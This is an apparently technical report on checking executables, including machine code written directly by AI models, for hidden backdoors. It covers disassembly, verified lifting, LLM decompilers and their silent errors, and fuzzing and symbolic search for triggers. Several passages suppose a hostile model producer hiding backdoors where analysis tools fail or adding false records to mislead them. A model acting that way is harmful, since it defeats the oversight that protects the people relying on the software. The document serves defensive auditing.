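x86 instructions can be one to 15 bytes long, and the same bytes can encode different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. *Low-Level Static Analysis for Memory Usage and Control Flow Recovery* (Bockenek, 2023) gives the example of the bytes `3d c3 00 00 00`. A processor that starts at the first byte compares a register with the number 195, but if it starts at the second byte, it returns from the current function.

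| Start at | Bytes used | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| first byte | `3d c3 00 00 00` | `cmp eax, 0xc3` (compare with 195) |
| second byte | `c3` | `ret` (return to the caller) |
| third or fourth byte | `00 00` | `add [eax], al` (add to a byte in memory) |
| fifth byte | `00` and whatever follows | depends on the next byte |

A listing normally shows only the first reading, but a program that jumps to the second byte will execute the return.

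AArch64 avoids this problem because its four-byte instructions always start at addresses that are multiples of four, so there is only one way to divide up the `max` function. A disassembler still has to decide whether each word is an instruction or data. The middle word of `max`, 1a81c000, is also the number 444,710,912, which a program could store among its instructions as a constant.

### Sweeping through the file or following the jumps

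A linear-sweep disassembler decodes one instruction, moves to the byte after it, and repeats until the end of the code. It covers all the code, but it also decodes any data mixed in as if it were instructions. On x86, the last of these false instructions may end in the middle of a real one.

A recursive disassembler starts where the program starts and follows each jump and call to its destination. It mostly avoids decoding data as instructions, because a working program does not execute data. However, it cannot follow indirect jumps, which take their destination from a register or from memory while the program runs. Compilers use them for C's `switch` statement, among other things.

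No tool can always answer these questions correctly, for the same reason that no tool can detect every leak. If a program runs another program P and then jumps to a block of bytes, those bytes are code only if P finishes, and no tool can always determine whether P finishes. Replacing that jump with an indirect jump or a call shows that finding jump destinations or where functions begin is just as hard.

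Bockenek points out that the questions are also circular in practice. To find the instructions, a tool must determine where the jumps go, which requires having already analysed the instructions. Most tools get around this with heuristics, such as searching for the instructions that compilers usually put at the beginning of a function.

### How much disassemblers miss

Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough measurements, in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly*. They built 3,788 x86 executables with modified compilers that recorded where every instruction was, then ran nine open-source and two commercial disassemblers on them. The table gives some of the results for Linux programs compiled at O2, a common optimisation setting.

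| Tool | Real instructions found, average | Real instructions found, worst file | Reported instructions that were real, worst file |
|---|---|---|---|
| objdump (linear sweep) | 99.94% | 99.56% | 84.76% |
| angr (recursive, then sweeps the gaps) | 99.98% | 99.23% | 99.79% |
| IDA Pro (commercial) | 99.95% | 98.15% | 99.76% |
| Ghidra (recursive) | 94.90% | 51.31% | 99.68% |
| Ghidra without exception records | 80.65% | 2.06% | 99.64% |
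| radare2 (recursive) | 78.80% | 8.55% | 99.29% |

objdump did badly on OpenSSL, whose hand-written assembly files contain a lot of data. Recursive tools rarely reported false instructions but could miss most of a program. With their heuristics turned off, they missed 49.35% of the code on average.

These versions date from 2020 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But even a tool that recovers 99.95% of instructions would miss 500 in a program of a million, and a backdoor can be much smaller than that. A hostile producer could also put one where a particular tool is likely to fail.

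### What lifting adds

A list of instructions leaves many of their effects implicit. For example, `cmp w0, w1` does not mention the flags that it sets. Lifting translates machine instructions into intermediate code that states each effect separately, so that one analysis tool can work on programs for different processors. Lifting the first two instructions of `max` gives something like this:

```
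t  = w0 - w1
Z  = 1 if t is zero, otherwise 0
N  = the top bit of t
V  = 1 if the signed subtraction overflowed, otherwise 0
w0 = w0 if (Z = 0 and N = V), otherwise w1
```

The last line gives the processor's definition of "greater than". Suppose the lifter's programmer had forgotten about overflow and written "Z = 0 and N = 0". The lifted program would still be right for most everyday numbers. But given 2,000,000,000 and −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large for a signed 32-bit integer and wraps round to a negative number, so the lifted program would return the smaller input, while the executable would correctly return the larger.

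The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A lifter that confused "higher" with "greater than" would turn the altered `max` back into the correct one. An analyst could then test the lifted code, or prove it correct, and still miss the fault in the file.

Mistakes like this can go unnoticed for a long time. Bockenek's group first used a decoding library that got the operand sizes of some instructions wrong. They found out only when a colleague used part of their code in another project and noticed incorrect output.

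#### Readable or faithful

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Translation at Runtime*, compare lifters and translators by how faithfully they preserve a program's behaviour. They rate mctoll, RetDec and rev.ng, which try to produce tidy LLVM IR with variables and types, as low. They rate McSema, which imitates each instruction on a simulated processor, as medium. Apart from their own translator, every tool they rate as high works while the program is running.

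That last group is less useful to an evaluator than its rating suggests. A tool that translates code as it runs covers only the code that the chosen inputs reach, so it misses a backdoor unless one of those inputs triggers it.

Another option is translation validation, which means checking each translation instead of proving the whole translator correct. *Scalable Validation of Binary Lifters* (Dasgupta, Dinesh and colleagues, 2020) applies this to binary lifters. Liu and colleagues do something similar for machine code that a language model has translated for another processor, splitting it into short pieces and checking that each piece is equivalent to the original. These checks can catch a mistranslated instruction, but not an instruction that the disassembler never found.

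### Lifting with a proof

*Formally Verified Lifting of C-compiled x86-64 Binaries* (Verbeek, Bockenek and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems together. Its method builds a graph meant to contain every path the program could take, though the graph may also include paths that never happen.

Each point in the graph combines an instruction's address with facts that hold whenever the program reaches it, such as that a register contains a number below 195. Each arrow is an instruction, and the method shows that if the facts before the instruction are true, the facts after it are too. The facts must also be strong enough to limit which instructions can come next. When two paths meet, the method merges the facts from both. If a value is 3 on one path and 4 on the other, the merged fact is that it lies between 3 and 4.

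Bockenek's five bytes come from a routine that looks up an address in a table, writes it to one place in memory, writes the number 1 to another place, and then jumps to whatever address the first place holds. If both places are the same, the 1 overwrites the stored address, so the program jumps to address 1, the second of the five bytes, and executes the hidden `ret`. The graph includes that path because nothing in the routine prevents the two places from being the same.

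For each function, the method tries to prove three things:

- The function does not overwrite its return address, which tells the processor where to continue afterwards. The return address sits on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the function's temporary data.
- Its indirect jumps have a limited set of destinations.
- It follows the calling convention, the rules about which registers a function must leave as it found them.

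#### How often it succeeds

The researchers tested the method on Xen, which runs several operating systems on one machine. The method produced graphs for 45 of 63 programs and 2,115 of 2,151 library functions, about 400,000 instructions in all. Of the 18 programs that failed, 13 used multiple threads, which the method does not support. It could not prove that a return address was safe in four others, and the last exceeded the four-hour limit.

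The 98% success rate for library functions overstates how complete the method is. According to the table in Bockenek's dissertation, the method resolved only one indirect jump or call in those functions and left 244 jumps and 720 calls unresolved. It marks each unresolved jump or call in its output, and it continues past an unresolved call by assuming that the call goes to an unknown external function that obeys the usual rules. An evaluator therefore has to look for these marks as well as check that the tool produced a graph.

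The results were cleaner for six macOS command-line programs, including `tar` and `gzip`. They had 16,078 instructions, and the method resolved all 37 of their indirect jumps or calls. The researchers exported the graphs to Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and it proved every step automatically. The evaluator then does not have to trust the lifter's code, but still has to trust the formal description of what each instruction does.

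Some guarantees are also conditional. In one deliberately vulnerable program, a call to the standard function `memset` writes 48 bytes into a space where only 32 are safe, which lets an attacker overwrite the return address. The lifter reported no error and produced a graph, along with the condition that `memset` must not overwrite the return address. Anyone who accepted the graph without checking that condition would have approved the vulnerable program.

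#### Later work on pointers

Much of the difficulty is working out which memory locations a write can change. In 2025 some of the same researchers published a pointer analysis that gives a set of possible locations for each write, with a formal proof that the set includes every real one. Users can choose a coarser version for difficult code, which gives larger sets but keeps the guarantee.

In *Verifiably Correct Lifting of Position-Independent x86-64 Binaries to Symbolized Assembly*, Verbeek, Naus and Ravindran (2024) extended verified lifting to produce assembly that engineers can edit and turn back into an executable. Isabelle/HOL checks a certificate that comes with the assembly. According to the instructions for the group's tool, FoxDec, users still need to examine leftover function pointers by hand and add any functions the tool missed.

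### Keeping every possible reading

A lifter can also avoid deciding which bytes are code by treating every byte as the possible start of an instruction. Mirrorball, the system presented in *No Bit Left Behind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does this for whole x86-64 programs. It starts decoding at each byte of the executable's code sections and continues to the next jump, call or return. Each valid instruction sequence becomes a separate block of LLVM IR.

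Where a jump has a fixed destination, Mirrorball connects the two blocks directly. For an indirect jump or a return, the new program looks up the address at run time in a table of all the blocks. An ordinary LLVM compiler then compiles the result into a new executable, which includes the original file as read-only data so that the program can still read its constants.

The processor can start an instruction only at a byte in the code sections, and Mirrorball has decoded from every one of them. The same bytes read from the same starting point always give the same instruction, so the table contains every block the original program could reach, unless the program creates new code as it runs. The result also depends on correct handling of calls to outside libraries and on correct descriptions of the instructions, which Mirrorball takes from the widely used emulator QEMU.

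Mirrorball successfully rebuilt all 12 programs in SPECint 2006, a standard set of benchmarks, and their output matched the originals. It also translated all 12 to AArch64. The cost was high:

| Measure | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Number of blocks | 49.6 times |
| File size | 73.5 times |
| Running time on the same kind of processor | 3.74 times |
| Running time after translation to AArch64 | 12.33 times |

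The prototype does not support multiple threads or C++ exceptions. Huang and colleagues conclude that brute-force lifting in this form is unlikely to be practical. Chen, McGowan and Franz (2026) describe a faster related system in *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* and report that it matches or beats QEMU's speed on most of the same benchmarks.

For an evaluator, imprecision is a bigger problem than speed. Mirrorball's graph allows every return to go to any valid block, so it contains a path from almost anywhere to almost anywhere else. If the file contains a system call that sends data, an evaluator can rarely prove from the graph alone that a given function cannot reach it. An evaluator needs a graph that includes every real path but excludes enough impossible ones to rule out some behaviors.

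### When no compiler made the file

All of these measurements come from compiled programs, some with hand-written assembly mixed in. None of the studies tested machine code that an AI model had written directly, so their success rates may not apply to it. Hand-written assembly is the nearest comparison, and Di Federico, Payer and Agosta reported in *REV.NG* (2017) that analysis tools had particular difficulty with it.

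The two Ghidra rows in the disassembler table suggest how much a disassembler can depend on compiler conventions. Modern compilers add a record for each function so that the program can recover from errors, and Ghidra uses these records to find functions. Without them, it found 81% of the instructions on average instead of 95%, and only 2% in the worst file. A model writing bytes directly would not necessarily include such records, and a hostile one could include false ones.

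Tools check some of their assumptions and simply rely on others.

| Assumption | Does anything check it? | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Functions begin in a familiar way | no; ordinary disassemblers rely on it | code is missing from the listing, often without a warning |
| The return address stays intact | yes, in verified lifting | the lifter refuses to produce a graph |
| Functions restore the stack and certain registers | yes, for the program's own functions | the lifter reports an error |
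| Outside functions leave the caller's stack alone | no, but the verified lifter states it as a condition | the guarantee fails unless somebody checks the condition |
| The program has only one thread | partly | another thread may change memory that the analysis treats as fixed |
| The code does not change while running | no; the operating system can enforce it | the listing describes code that is no longer there |
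| The tool describes each instruction correctly | sometimes, by separate validation | wrong results without an error |

The thread check, for example, relies on an assumption that suits compiled code. Bockenek identified multithreaded programs mainly by looking for calls to the usual thread library. Machine-written code could start a thread by calling the operating system directly, and a search for library calls would miss it.

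In the example with the two writes, Bockenek also leaves out the case where the two areas of memory partly overlap, on the grounds that this "rarely occurs in binaries compiled from source code". Models do not always follow the patterns compilers usually produce. For example, one of the edits in Chacón Sartori's tests removed the instruction that sets the frame pointer.

Exceptions are another gap, because a C++ program that hits an error can leave several functions at once without returning from them normally. Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran note that standard control-flow graphs omit these paths. They recover the paths from records that the compiler put in the file, which again may not exist if there was no compiler.

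Compiled code sometimes breaks the rules too, so a failed check is not evidence of bad intent. For example, the verified lifter rejected a function in Apple's copy of `zip` because the compiler had added a helper that made it impossible to establish how much stack space the function used.

### Rejecting what nobody can map

An evaluator should reject an executable if nobody can recover its control flow soundly, meaning with a guarantee that no real path is missing. Otherwise, later findings about the program may not apply to the part that does the harm. For the ward's dosing service, the evaluator should require a complete control-flow graph from a verified lifter, with no unresolved jumps or calls and every condition checked. Assumptions the lifter does not check need separate evidence. For example, the operating system can stop the program from changing its own code, and the evaluator can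 search the recovered instructions for system calls that start threads.

This strict rule would exclude many of the Xen programs, which are mature and widely used, and a hospital that depends on old software may have no replacement for it. The rule is much easier to apply to a new file. The researchers had to work with Apple's `zip` as it was, but a hospital commissioning a new program can send it back, and the producer can have the model rewrite it with one thread, ordinary calling conventions and few indirect jumps, perhaps making it slightly slower.

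## Recovering readable source: decompilers and how far to believe them

Reading a program as a list of instructions is slow, even when the list is complete. A decompiler turns the instructions into source-like code, usually C. If reviewers could trust that code, they could read it much as they read any other source.

Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, trace decompilation back to the 1960s. Traditional decompilers, such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays, use fixed rules to translate the instructions into intermediate code, work out which values are numbers and which are addresses, reconstruct loops and conditions from the jumps, and print the result. Since 2018, researchers have also trained neural models on pairs of source code and compiled code. Some start from the assembly, while others refine a traditional decompiler's output. Both traditional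 and neural decompilers inherit any mistakes in the disassembly.

### Visible gaps and invisible guesses

For the `max` function, a traditional decompiler might print this:

```c
int FUN_00101000(int param_1, int param_2)
{
  if (param_1 <= param_2) { param_1 = param_2; }
  return param_1;
}
```

The names are obviously placeholders. In the altered version the types would probably be `uint`, because the comparison is unsigned, and a careful reader could notice that. Larger functions look worse. They contain types such as `undefined4`, which means four bytes of unknown type, and expressions such as `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which means the four bytes stored 40 bytes after the address `a1`, where the original source probably had a named field. But a reader can at least see which names and types the tool failed to recover.

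A language model would probably write `int max(int a, int b)`, which is right for the original file. But it also has to replace `a1 + 40` with something like `patient->weight`, and a reader can't tell whether that name and type came from evidence in the file or a guess.

A model can get the logic wrong too. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) describe a function that splits a number into two factors. Ghidra's version is correct but full of placeholders and a `goto`. The version by LLM4Decompile, a language model trained to decompile, is short and clear, but it leaves out the check that the two factors multiply to the original number. Both versions return 4 and 3 for 12, but for 10 the model's version returns 3 and 3 instead of the original's 5 and 2.

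### Code that compiles more often and matches less

Researchers usually judge such models by whether the recovered code compiles and passes a few tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured what those tests miss. Their method, Decompile-Diverge, uses a fuzzer, which generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, to build a collection of inputs for the original function. It then runs the recompiled function on the same inputs and counts the two as matching only if they agree every time on the return value, the bytes written and the program's global variables. No collection covers every input, so the true rate of agreement may be lower than the measured one. The method also needs the original source, so it can grade decompilers but can't help an evaluator who has only the executable.

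One of the test functions, `decode6`, shows how a rewrite can pass its tests and still be wrong. It converts a position in a list into *x* and *y* coordinates in an image divided into vertical bands. Each band is six columns wide except the last, which contains the remaining columns. None of the benchmark's ten tests reaches the last band.

SK2Decompile, another specialised model, passed all ten, but its version used one variable for both the usual band width of six and the width of the current band. In an image 16 wide and 8 high, a full band holds 6 × 8 = 48 positions, so position 100 comes after two full bands and falls in the last band, which is 4 columns wide. The original function skips the first 96 positions, leaving 4, and returns (12, 6). SK2Decompile's version has already changed the width to 4, so it skips only 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 positions, leaving 36, and returns (8, −2), which is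 outside the image.

LLM4Decompile's version also passed all ten tests. It replaced a division with a multiplication, which is harmless unless the product is too large for a 64-bit integer. For position 0 in an image 10 billion wide and a billion high, it returns a *y* of about −2 × 10<sup>18</sup> instead of about a billion. Real images are never that large, so this error matters less unless an attacker can choose the numbers. On 100 generated inputs, SK2Decompile's version matched 70 times and LLM4Decompile's 66 times. The output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays matched every time.

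Across the three standard benchmarks that come with tests, 4.9% of the recovered functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently on the generated inputs. For one system on one benchmark, the figure was 13%. The researchers then collected 300 functions from open-source libraries (291 of them usable) and 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The table gives percentages of all usable functions in each set.

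| System | Library functions that compile | Library functions that match | Vulnerable functions that compile | Vulnerable functions that match | Vulnerable functions that no longer crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90% | 62% | 64% | 38% | 9% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model, refining Ghidra | 74% | 69% | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
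| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80% | 71% | 31% | 25% | 3% |
| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly | 41% | 28% | 23% | 8% | 4% |

LLM4Decompile, the refining model with the highest build rate, raised the share of library functions that compiled from Ghidra's 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original fell from 74% to 62%. Ghidra's functions were almost always correct when they compiled, while about three in ten of LLM4Decompile's compiled functions were wrong. Successful compilation is therefore decent evidence that a traditional decompiler's output is correct, but poor evidence for this model's output.

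The last column is the most worrying for an auditor. Each vulnerable function was tested with an input that crashed the original. In 25 of the 287 cases (8.7%), LLM4Decompile's output compiled but no longer crashed on that input. An auditor who read the recovered code might find nothing wrong and approve an executable that still had the flaw.

Liu and colleagues connect these failures to how models fill gaps. Among the library functions that compiled, 53% of those containing a field, type or function call that the model had introduced behaved differently, compared with 20% of the rest. This is a correlation, and models may both invent more and make more mistakes on harder functions. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, only 12% of the introduced names had no counterpart in the program, and the others renamed or replaced something real. DeGPT, which makes small edits to Ghidra's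 output and keeps most of the placeholders, also kept most of Ghidra's accuracy. An evaluator who uses a model to improve readability should prefer one that edits in this way, and keep the unedited version beside it.

The study did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may well make fewer of these mistakes, but any they did make would be just as hard to see.

### Optimised code, small processors and other languages

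Kohli and colleagues tested eight recovery methods on a wider range of executables. They compiled 500 C functions for nine kinds of processor at five optimisation settings, with and without names, which gave 45,000 samples. The best method, Agent4Decompile, sends compiler errors and failed tests back to the model for another attempt. Its code compiled and passed the tests 58% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best method. The tests come from ExeBench, the benchmark that includes `decode6`, so some of the passing functions are probably wrong as well.

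Success fell steadily as the compiler optimised more heavily. It was also lower for Thumb2, the compact instruction set used by the small Arm processors in many embedded devices. Agent4Decompile succeeded on 41% of Thumb2 samples, compared with 64% for ordinary PC processors. This is unfortunate because people most often need to recover lost source for embedded devices. Stripping the names made little difference to the best methods' test results.

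The researchers also translated 50 of the functions into five other languages, compiled them, and used a mid-sized open-weight model to recover the source. The table shows how often the recovered code passed the tests after one round of compiler feedback.

| Language of the original | Recovered in the same language | Recovered as C |
|---|---|---|
| C | 59% | 59% |
| Fortran | 11% | 29% |
| C++ | 12% | 27% |
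| Ada | 1% | 13% |
| Rust | 1% | 10% |

Recovering Go executables as Go source succeeded 16% of the time, and recovering them as C did no better. Go and Rust executables contain a lot of code for tasks such as managing memory and checking array bounds, which the model could not turn into plain C. Much of the recovered C++ and Rust compiled, but the test program could not call it because the functions had the wrong number or types of inputs or outputs. Traditional decompilers produce C-like output whatever the original language was, which may be part of the problem.

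As with the disassembler measurements, all of this code came from compilers, so the figures may not apply to machine code that a model writes directly.

### Guessing first and proving afterwards

An unreliable decompiler can still be useful if something reliable checks its output. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a decompiler built on this principle. It takes the output of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert translates C to assembly in stages, and DeCompCert works back through nine of them.

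At several of DeCompCert's stages, an untrusted program guesses what the code looked like one level higher. A validator then runs the corresponding CompCert stage forwards on the guess and accepts it if the result is exactly the code that DeCompCert started from. Each CompCert stage is proved to preserve behaviour, so an accepted guess must behave like the code below it. A bad guess only leads to a rejection. Where exact equality would be too strict, the validator allows certain differences that have been proved harmless. The remaining stages need no guessing, and each has its own proof.

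Given the correct function signatures, DeCompCert recovered all 3,173 of its test inputs, most of them single source files, covering about 2.16 million lines of C. But compiling discards signatures, and a 64-bit value in a register could be a number or an address. Without signatures, DeCompCert alone recovered 1,874 of 3,164 inputs compiled without optimisation. Suggestions from system libraries and other decompilers, together with longer searches, raised the total to 2,606, or 82%. It never finished SQLite, a widely used database that it had to process as one enormous file.

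#### What the proof leaves open

The proof starts from assembly to which DeCompCert has already assigned signatures, and a wrong signature can be consistent enough to pass. Of the 1,198 accepted inputs whose signatures could be compared with the originals, only 112 had every signature right. An evaluator also has to trust the program that reads the assembly text.

Another gap comes from behaviour that C leaves undefined, such as division by zero. An AArch64 processor returns zero in that case, but a reader can't learn this from a recovered `x / y`, even if it compiles to exactly the right instruction. The proof covers only behaviour that C defines. To conclude that the C and the assembly behave identically, somebody also has to prove that the recovered program never does anything undefined. This extra proof matters because a hostile producer could put a backdoor in such a case.

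The output is also hard to read. It has about four times as many tokens as the original source and 17 times as many local variables, and it uses `goto` where a programmer would write a loop. It would still be easier to search than assembly, but reviewing a large program in this form would be slow.

DeCompCert's most serious restriction is that it accepts only AArch64 assembly from CompCert, which few vendors use. It could help a hospital that had lost the source code for a device whose software was compiled with CompCert. But if a model wrote the instructions directly, CompCert's stages probably wouldn't reproduce them, so the validators would reject nearly everything.

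### Weaker checks that cover more programs

In *Faultless*, Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz (2026) check a language model's output against a traditional decompiler's. Their tool gives each function symbols instead of numbers as inputs and derives formulas for what it returns, what it writes to memory and which other functions it calls. A solver then tries to prove that the two sets of formulas always agree.

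The researchers first tried Faultless on pairs that should be equivalent, each made up of a function's original source and Hex-Rays' version of it. It proved 51% of the pairs equivalent for unoptimised code and 43–45% for optimised code. On most of the rest, it crashed or could not decide, so a failure is weak evidence that the recovered code is wrong. A verdict of equivalence is more informative. In a separate experiment, Faultless declared 531 pairs equivalent, and only five of those verdicts were clearly wrong.

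Faultless can also help correct rewritten code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrote decompiled functions, and Faultless could confirm 73.5% of the results for unoptimised code. When the researchers sent the failures back for up to three more attempts, the figure rose to 92.1%. The share that Faultless could match to the original source rose only from 55.9% to 58.2%, so the extra attempts had mainly brought the model's code closer to the decompiler's. This helps an evaluator if the decompiler was right, but Faultless does not check the executable and would pass on any mistake the decompiler had made.

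Faultless also treats integers as unlimited in size where it can, because decompilers often get variable sizes wrong. Such integers never overflow, so Faultless could miss an error like the one LLM4Decompile made in `decode6`.

In *Revisiting Re-executability*, Hu, Wang and Leach (2026) compare the recovered code with the original executable instead. Their SymDec system recompiles the code and explores both programs with symbolic inputs, prioritizing parts that existing tests have not reached. If the solver finds an input on which the programs seem to differ, SymDec runs both on it to confirm the difference, then sends the result to a language model as a correction.

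Their example is a function that checks whether a request stays inside a buffer, a fixed area of memory. The recovered version does this in a sensible-looking way, adding the request's offset and length and comparing the sum with the buffer's size. But with 32-bit numbers, an offset of 4,294,967,040 and a length of 256 add up to zero. Decompilation has therefore introduced a vulnerability, because the recovered version accepts this request and the original rejects it.

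The researchers ran SymDec on 120 functions, each compiled in eight ways, for a total of 960 tasks. Among the first versions to pass all ten supplied tests, 4.5% still differed from the original, but ordinary fuzzing found differences in only 2.4%. For 56.5% of the tasks, the final code passed the tests and completed the symbolic comparison with no difference found. This does not prove that the code is equivalent to the original, because SymDec limits input size, the number of paths and the time spent on each program. For most of the remaining tasks, the comparison ran out of time or was incomplete.

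### Recompiling to the identical bytes

The strictest check compares bytes instead of behaviour. If the recovered source compiles to exactly the original bytes, it is a true source for that file, whether or not it resembles what the first programmer wrote. This is the rebuilding check in reverse, because the executable is fixed and the analyst adjusts the source until its compiled output matches. Like ordinary rebuilding, it would catch the altered `max`.

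Video-game hobbyists have done this for years under the name "matching decompilation". Willison's software blog explains that they write C code that matches the original game's registers and instruction order when compiled with the original tools and settings. They have finished decompiling *Super Mario 64* and one of the *Zelda* games this way, according to gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*. It also describes recovering 51% of the code in a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with help from Claude Code.

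The work suits AI agents because they can check each attempt automatically and try again. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that by October 2026 they had become so good at it that one of the hobby's main websites announced it would close. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaint that AI had "broken the community aspect". Success in these projects is much stronger evidence of correct recovery than a benchmark score, because a byte match doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tests.

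Decaf, a system built by Shypula and colleagues, uses a model to generate many source versions of an ordinary function, recompiles them and picks the one whose machine code is closest to the original's. On one set of optimised functions, its choice passed the tests 83.9% of the time and matched the original bytes 70.9% of the time. The strongest earlier model's rates were 26.0% and 19.1%.

A match doesn't guarantee that the source is readable. Hobbyists call it a "fake match" when strange code happens to compile to the right bytes. C compilers also let programmers embed assembly in a C file, so anyone could get a match by pasting in the disassembly, which would make the program no easier to understand. The evaluator has to forbid such tricks and still have someone read the code.

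#### Files that no compiler produced

Matching requires the same compiler, version and settings that built the original, which people can often identify for an old game. If a model wrote the bytes directly, there may be no C program that compiles to them with any compiler. A failed match would then show only that the file did not come from the compilers the evaluator tried.

Comparing a compiled file with its source can still narrow the search when someone has edited the file. In Chacón Sartori's tests, for example, only the changed function would fail to match its C source after an edit. Reviewers could read the source for the rest of the file and do the slower work of reading machine code only for that function.

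### Deploying the recovered source instead

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by not running the original file. The evaluator recovers the source with a decompiler or model, has people review and correct it, compiles it with an ordinary reproducible build, and deploys the result. The recovered code no longer has to be a faithful account of the original, because only the rebuilt program runs.

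Suppose the ward's dosing service contains a backdoor that the disassembler missed. If the evaluator reads the recovered C and approves the original executable, the hospital will deploy the backdoor. Compiling and running the recovered C instead would remove it. It would also remove the vulnerabilities that disappeared in LLM4Decompile's output, though by luck.

The remaining risk is that the new program may not work correctly. A mistake in decompiling, like the one in the buffer check, becomes a fault in the deployed service. Engineers should therefore run the old and new programs side by side on realistic requests, with the old one isolated from the network, and investigate every difference. A difference could come from a mistake in the new code or from something in the old file that nobody knew about.

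A backdoor that the decompiler recovers correctly will also be in the new program, so the recovered code needs careful review. Reviewers should judge each function by what it does, because its name may be only a model's guess. They should also leave out blocks of data that nobody can explain, since the xz attacker hid malicious code in files that looked like test data.

Recompiling recovered source has worked on a large scale under favourable conditions. With the correct signatures, Priya and colleagues recovered and recompiled the encryption libraries wolfSSL and OpenSSL. The rebuilt wolfSSL passed all 36 of its test runs, and the rebuilt OpenSSL passed all 836.

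Without such a tool, whole programs are much harder to get right than the success rates for single functions suggest. If each function had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a program of 100 functions would be entirely right only about 37% of the time. Somebody would have to find and fix the mistakes in the other programs. The new build would also lose most of any speed a model had gained by writing machine code directly. That hardly matters for the dosing service, since a compiler's version would be fast enough, but for a heavily used routine it could remove the reason for having the file.

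## Testing and searching for hidden behaviour

Sometimes a hospital has to run the original executable because nobody can recover source code that works as well. The evaluator can still search the executable for behaviour nobody asked for. It makes sense to start with automatic searches because they show people and AI agents where to read.

### Running the file in isolation

The evaluator first runs the file where it can do no harm. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses a typical arrangement for analysing unknown programs, a container (a closed-off environment on a computer) with the network switched off, the original files protected from changes and one folder for scratch work. Tools such as strace log every system call the program makes. If the program is a network service, the evaluator also has to supply a simulated client and record everything the service sends.

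For the ward's dosing service, the log should show the program reading the patient file and answering requests. An attempt to contact another address or start another program would stand out. But the log covers only what happened during the run, so it would miss a backdoor triggered by a special patient number. Setting the clock forward may reveal one triggered by a date.

A program can also check whether it is being analysed. One program in *CrackMeBench* looks for a debugger and times its own execution. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* notes that protections against analysis don't clearly show whether a file is malicious. But a dose calculator doesn't need them, so an evaluator who finds one in a newly commissioned file can reasonably send the file back.

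### Fuzzing for unusual system calls

AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, makes small random changes to inputs that have reached new code. When there is no source, it runs the executable in an emulator that records the path each input takes.

This feedback can make a trigger much easier to find. Suppose the ward's service compares a 64-bit field with a secret value. Guessing all eight bytes at once could take up to 2<sup>64</sup> tries, but AFL++ can split the comparison into eight one-byte comparisons, so that each correct byte counts as progress. Trying every value for one byte at a time takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries. Splitting doesn't help in this way if the program compares only a hash, because a nearly correct guess then brings the fuzzer no closer to a match than any other guess.

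AFL++ normally reports crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) instead detect backdoors by assuming that similar inputs should have similar effects on the operating system. For example, wrong passwords given to `sudo`, a Unix command for running programs as another user, should all produce an error message. If the wrong password `let_me_in` starts a program instead, there may be a backdoor.

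The ROSA tool first fuzzes the program for a minute to collect ordinary inputs, then continues fuzzing for hours. It compares each new input with the ordinary input that took the most similar path through the program, and reports the new input if the two led to different types of system call.

The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors, seven real and ten planted by a colleague. Each run lasted eight hours, and 156 of 180 runs found the backdoor. An expert had to check about seven reports per run, at roughly two minutes each. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never generated the trigger. No run found the backdoor in a Belkin router until the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at web addresses, after which seven of ten runs found it.

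ROSA's developers left out the xz backdoor because only someone with the attacker's private key can trigger it. ROSA compares the types of system call but not the amount of data, so it might also miss the ward's backdoor, which needs only the calls an ordinary request makes. It could miss a backdoor that gave one patient a dangerous dose for the same reason.

An earlier version of the program can be a better comparison. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, which fuzzes a new release for ten minutes. It raises an alarm only if an input leads to a set of system calls that is unusual for the new release and that the old release doesn't make. In tests on open-source projects, Lily caught 83% of releases containing a backdoor and flagged 4.3% of clean ones. This approach could suit an executable that a model has edited, because the evaluator may still have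 the original. It doesn't work for a file that a model wrote from scratch, and it would miss a backdoor already in the old version.

### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution calculates which inputs trigger a behaviour instead of guessing them. The tool treats the input as an unknown, *x*, and follows the paths through the program, collecting the conditions that *x* must satisfy on each one. Suppose the service leaks the patient file only when 3*x* + 7 equals 1,000,000. A solver can solve this equation to find the trigger, 333,331.

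The main difficulty is the number of paths through a program. Forty independent yes-or-no decisions give 2<sup>40</sup> paths, or about a trillion, and loops can add many more. Firmalice, a 2015 tool for finding ways around a login, analyses only the code that affects whether the program reaches one chosen operation. Somebody first has to find that operation in the machine code, as Kokkonis and colleagues point out. Hashed triggers are also a problem, because finding the input that activates one would mean reversing the hash.

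If the fuzzer and solver find no hidden behaviour, the evaluator can still list the code that neither of them reached. Much of it will be harmless, such as code for handling rare errors, but a backdoor with a well-hidden trigger would be there too. Reviewers can read this unreached code first, and use a debugger to force the program past a check and see what happens.

### Asking people and AI agents to read the code

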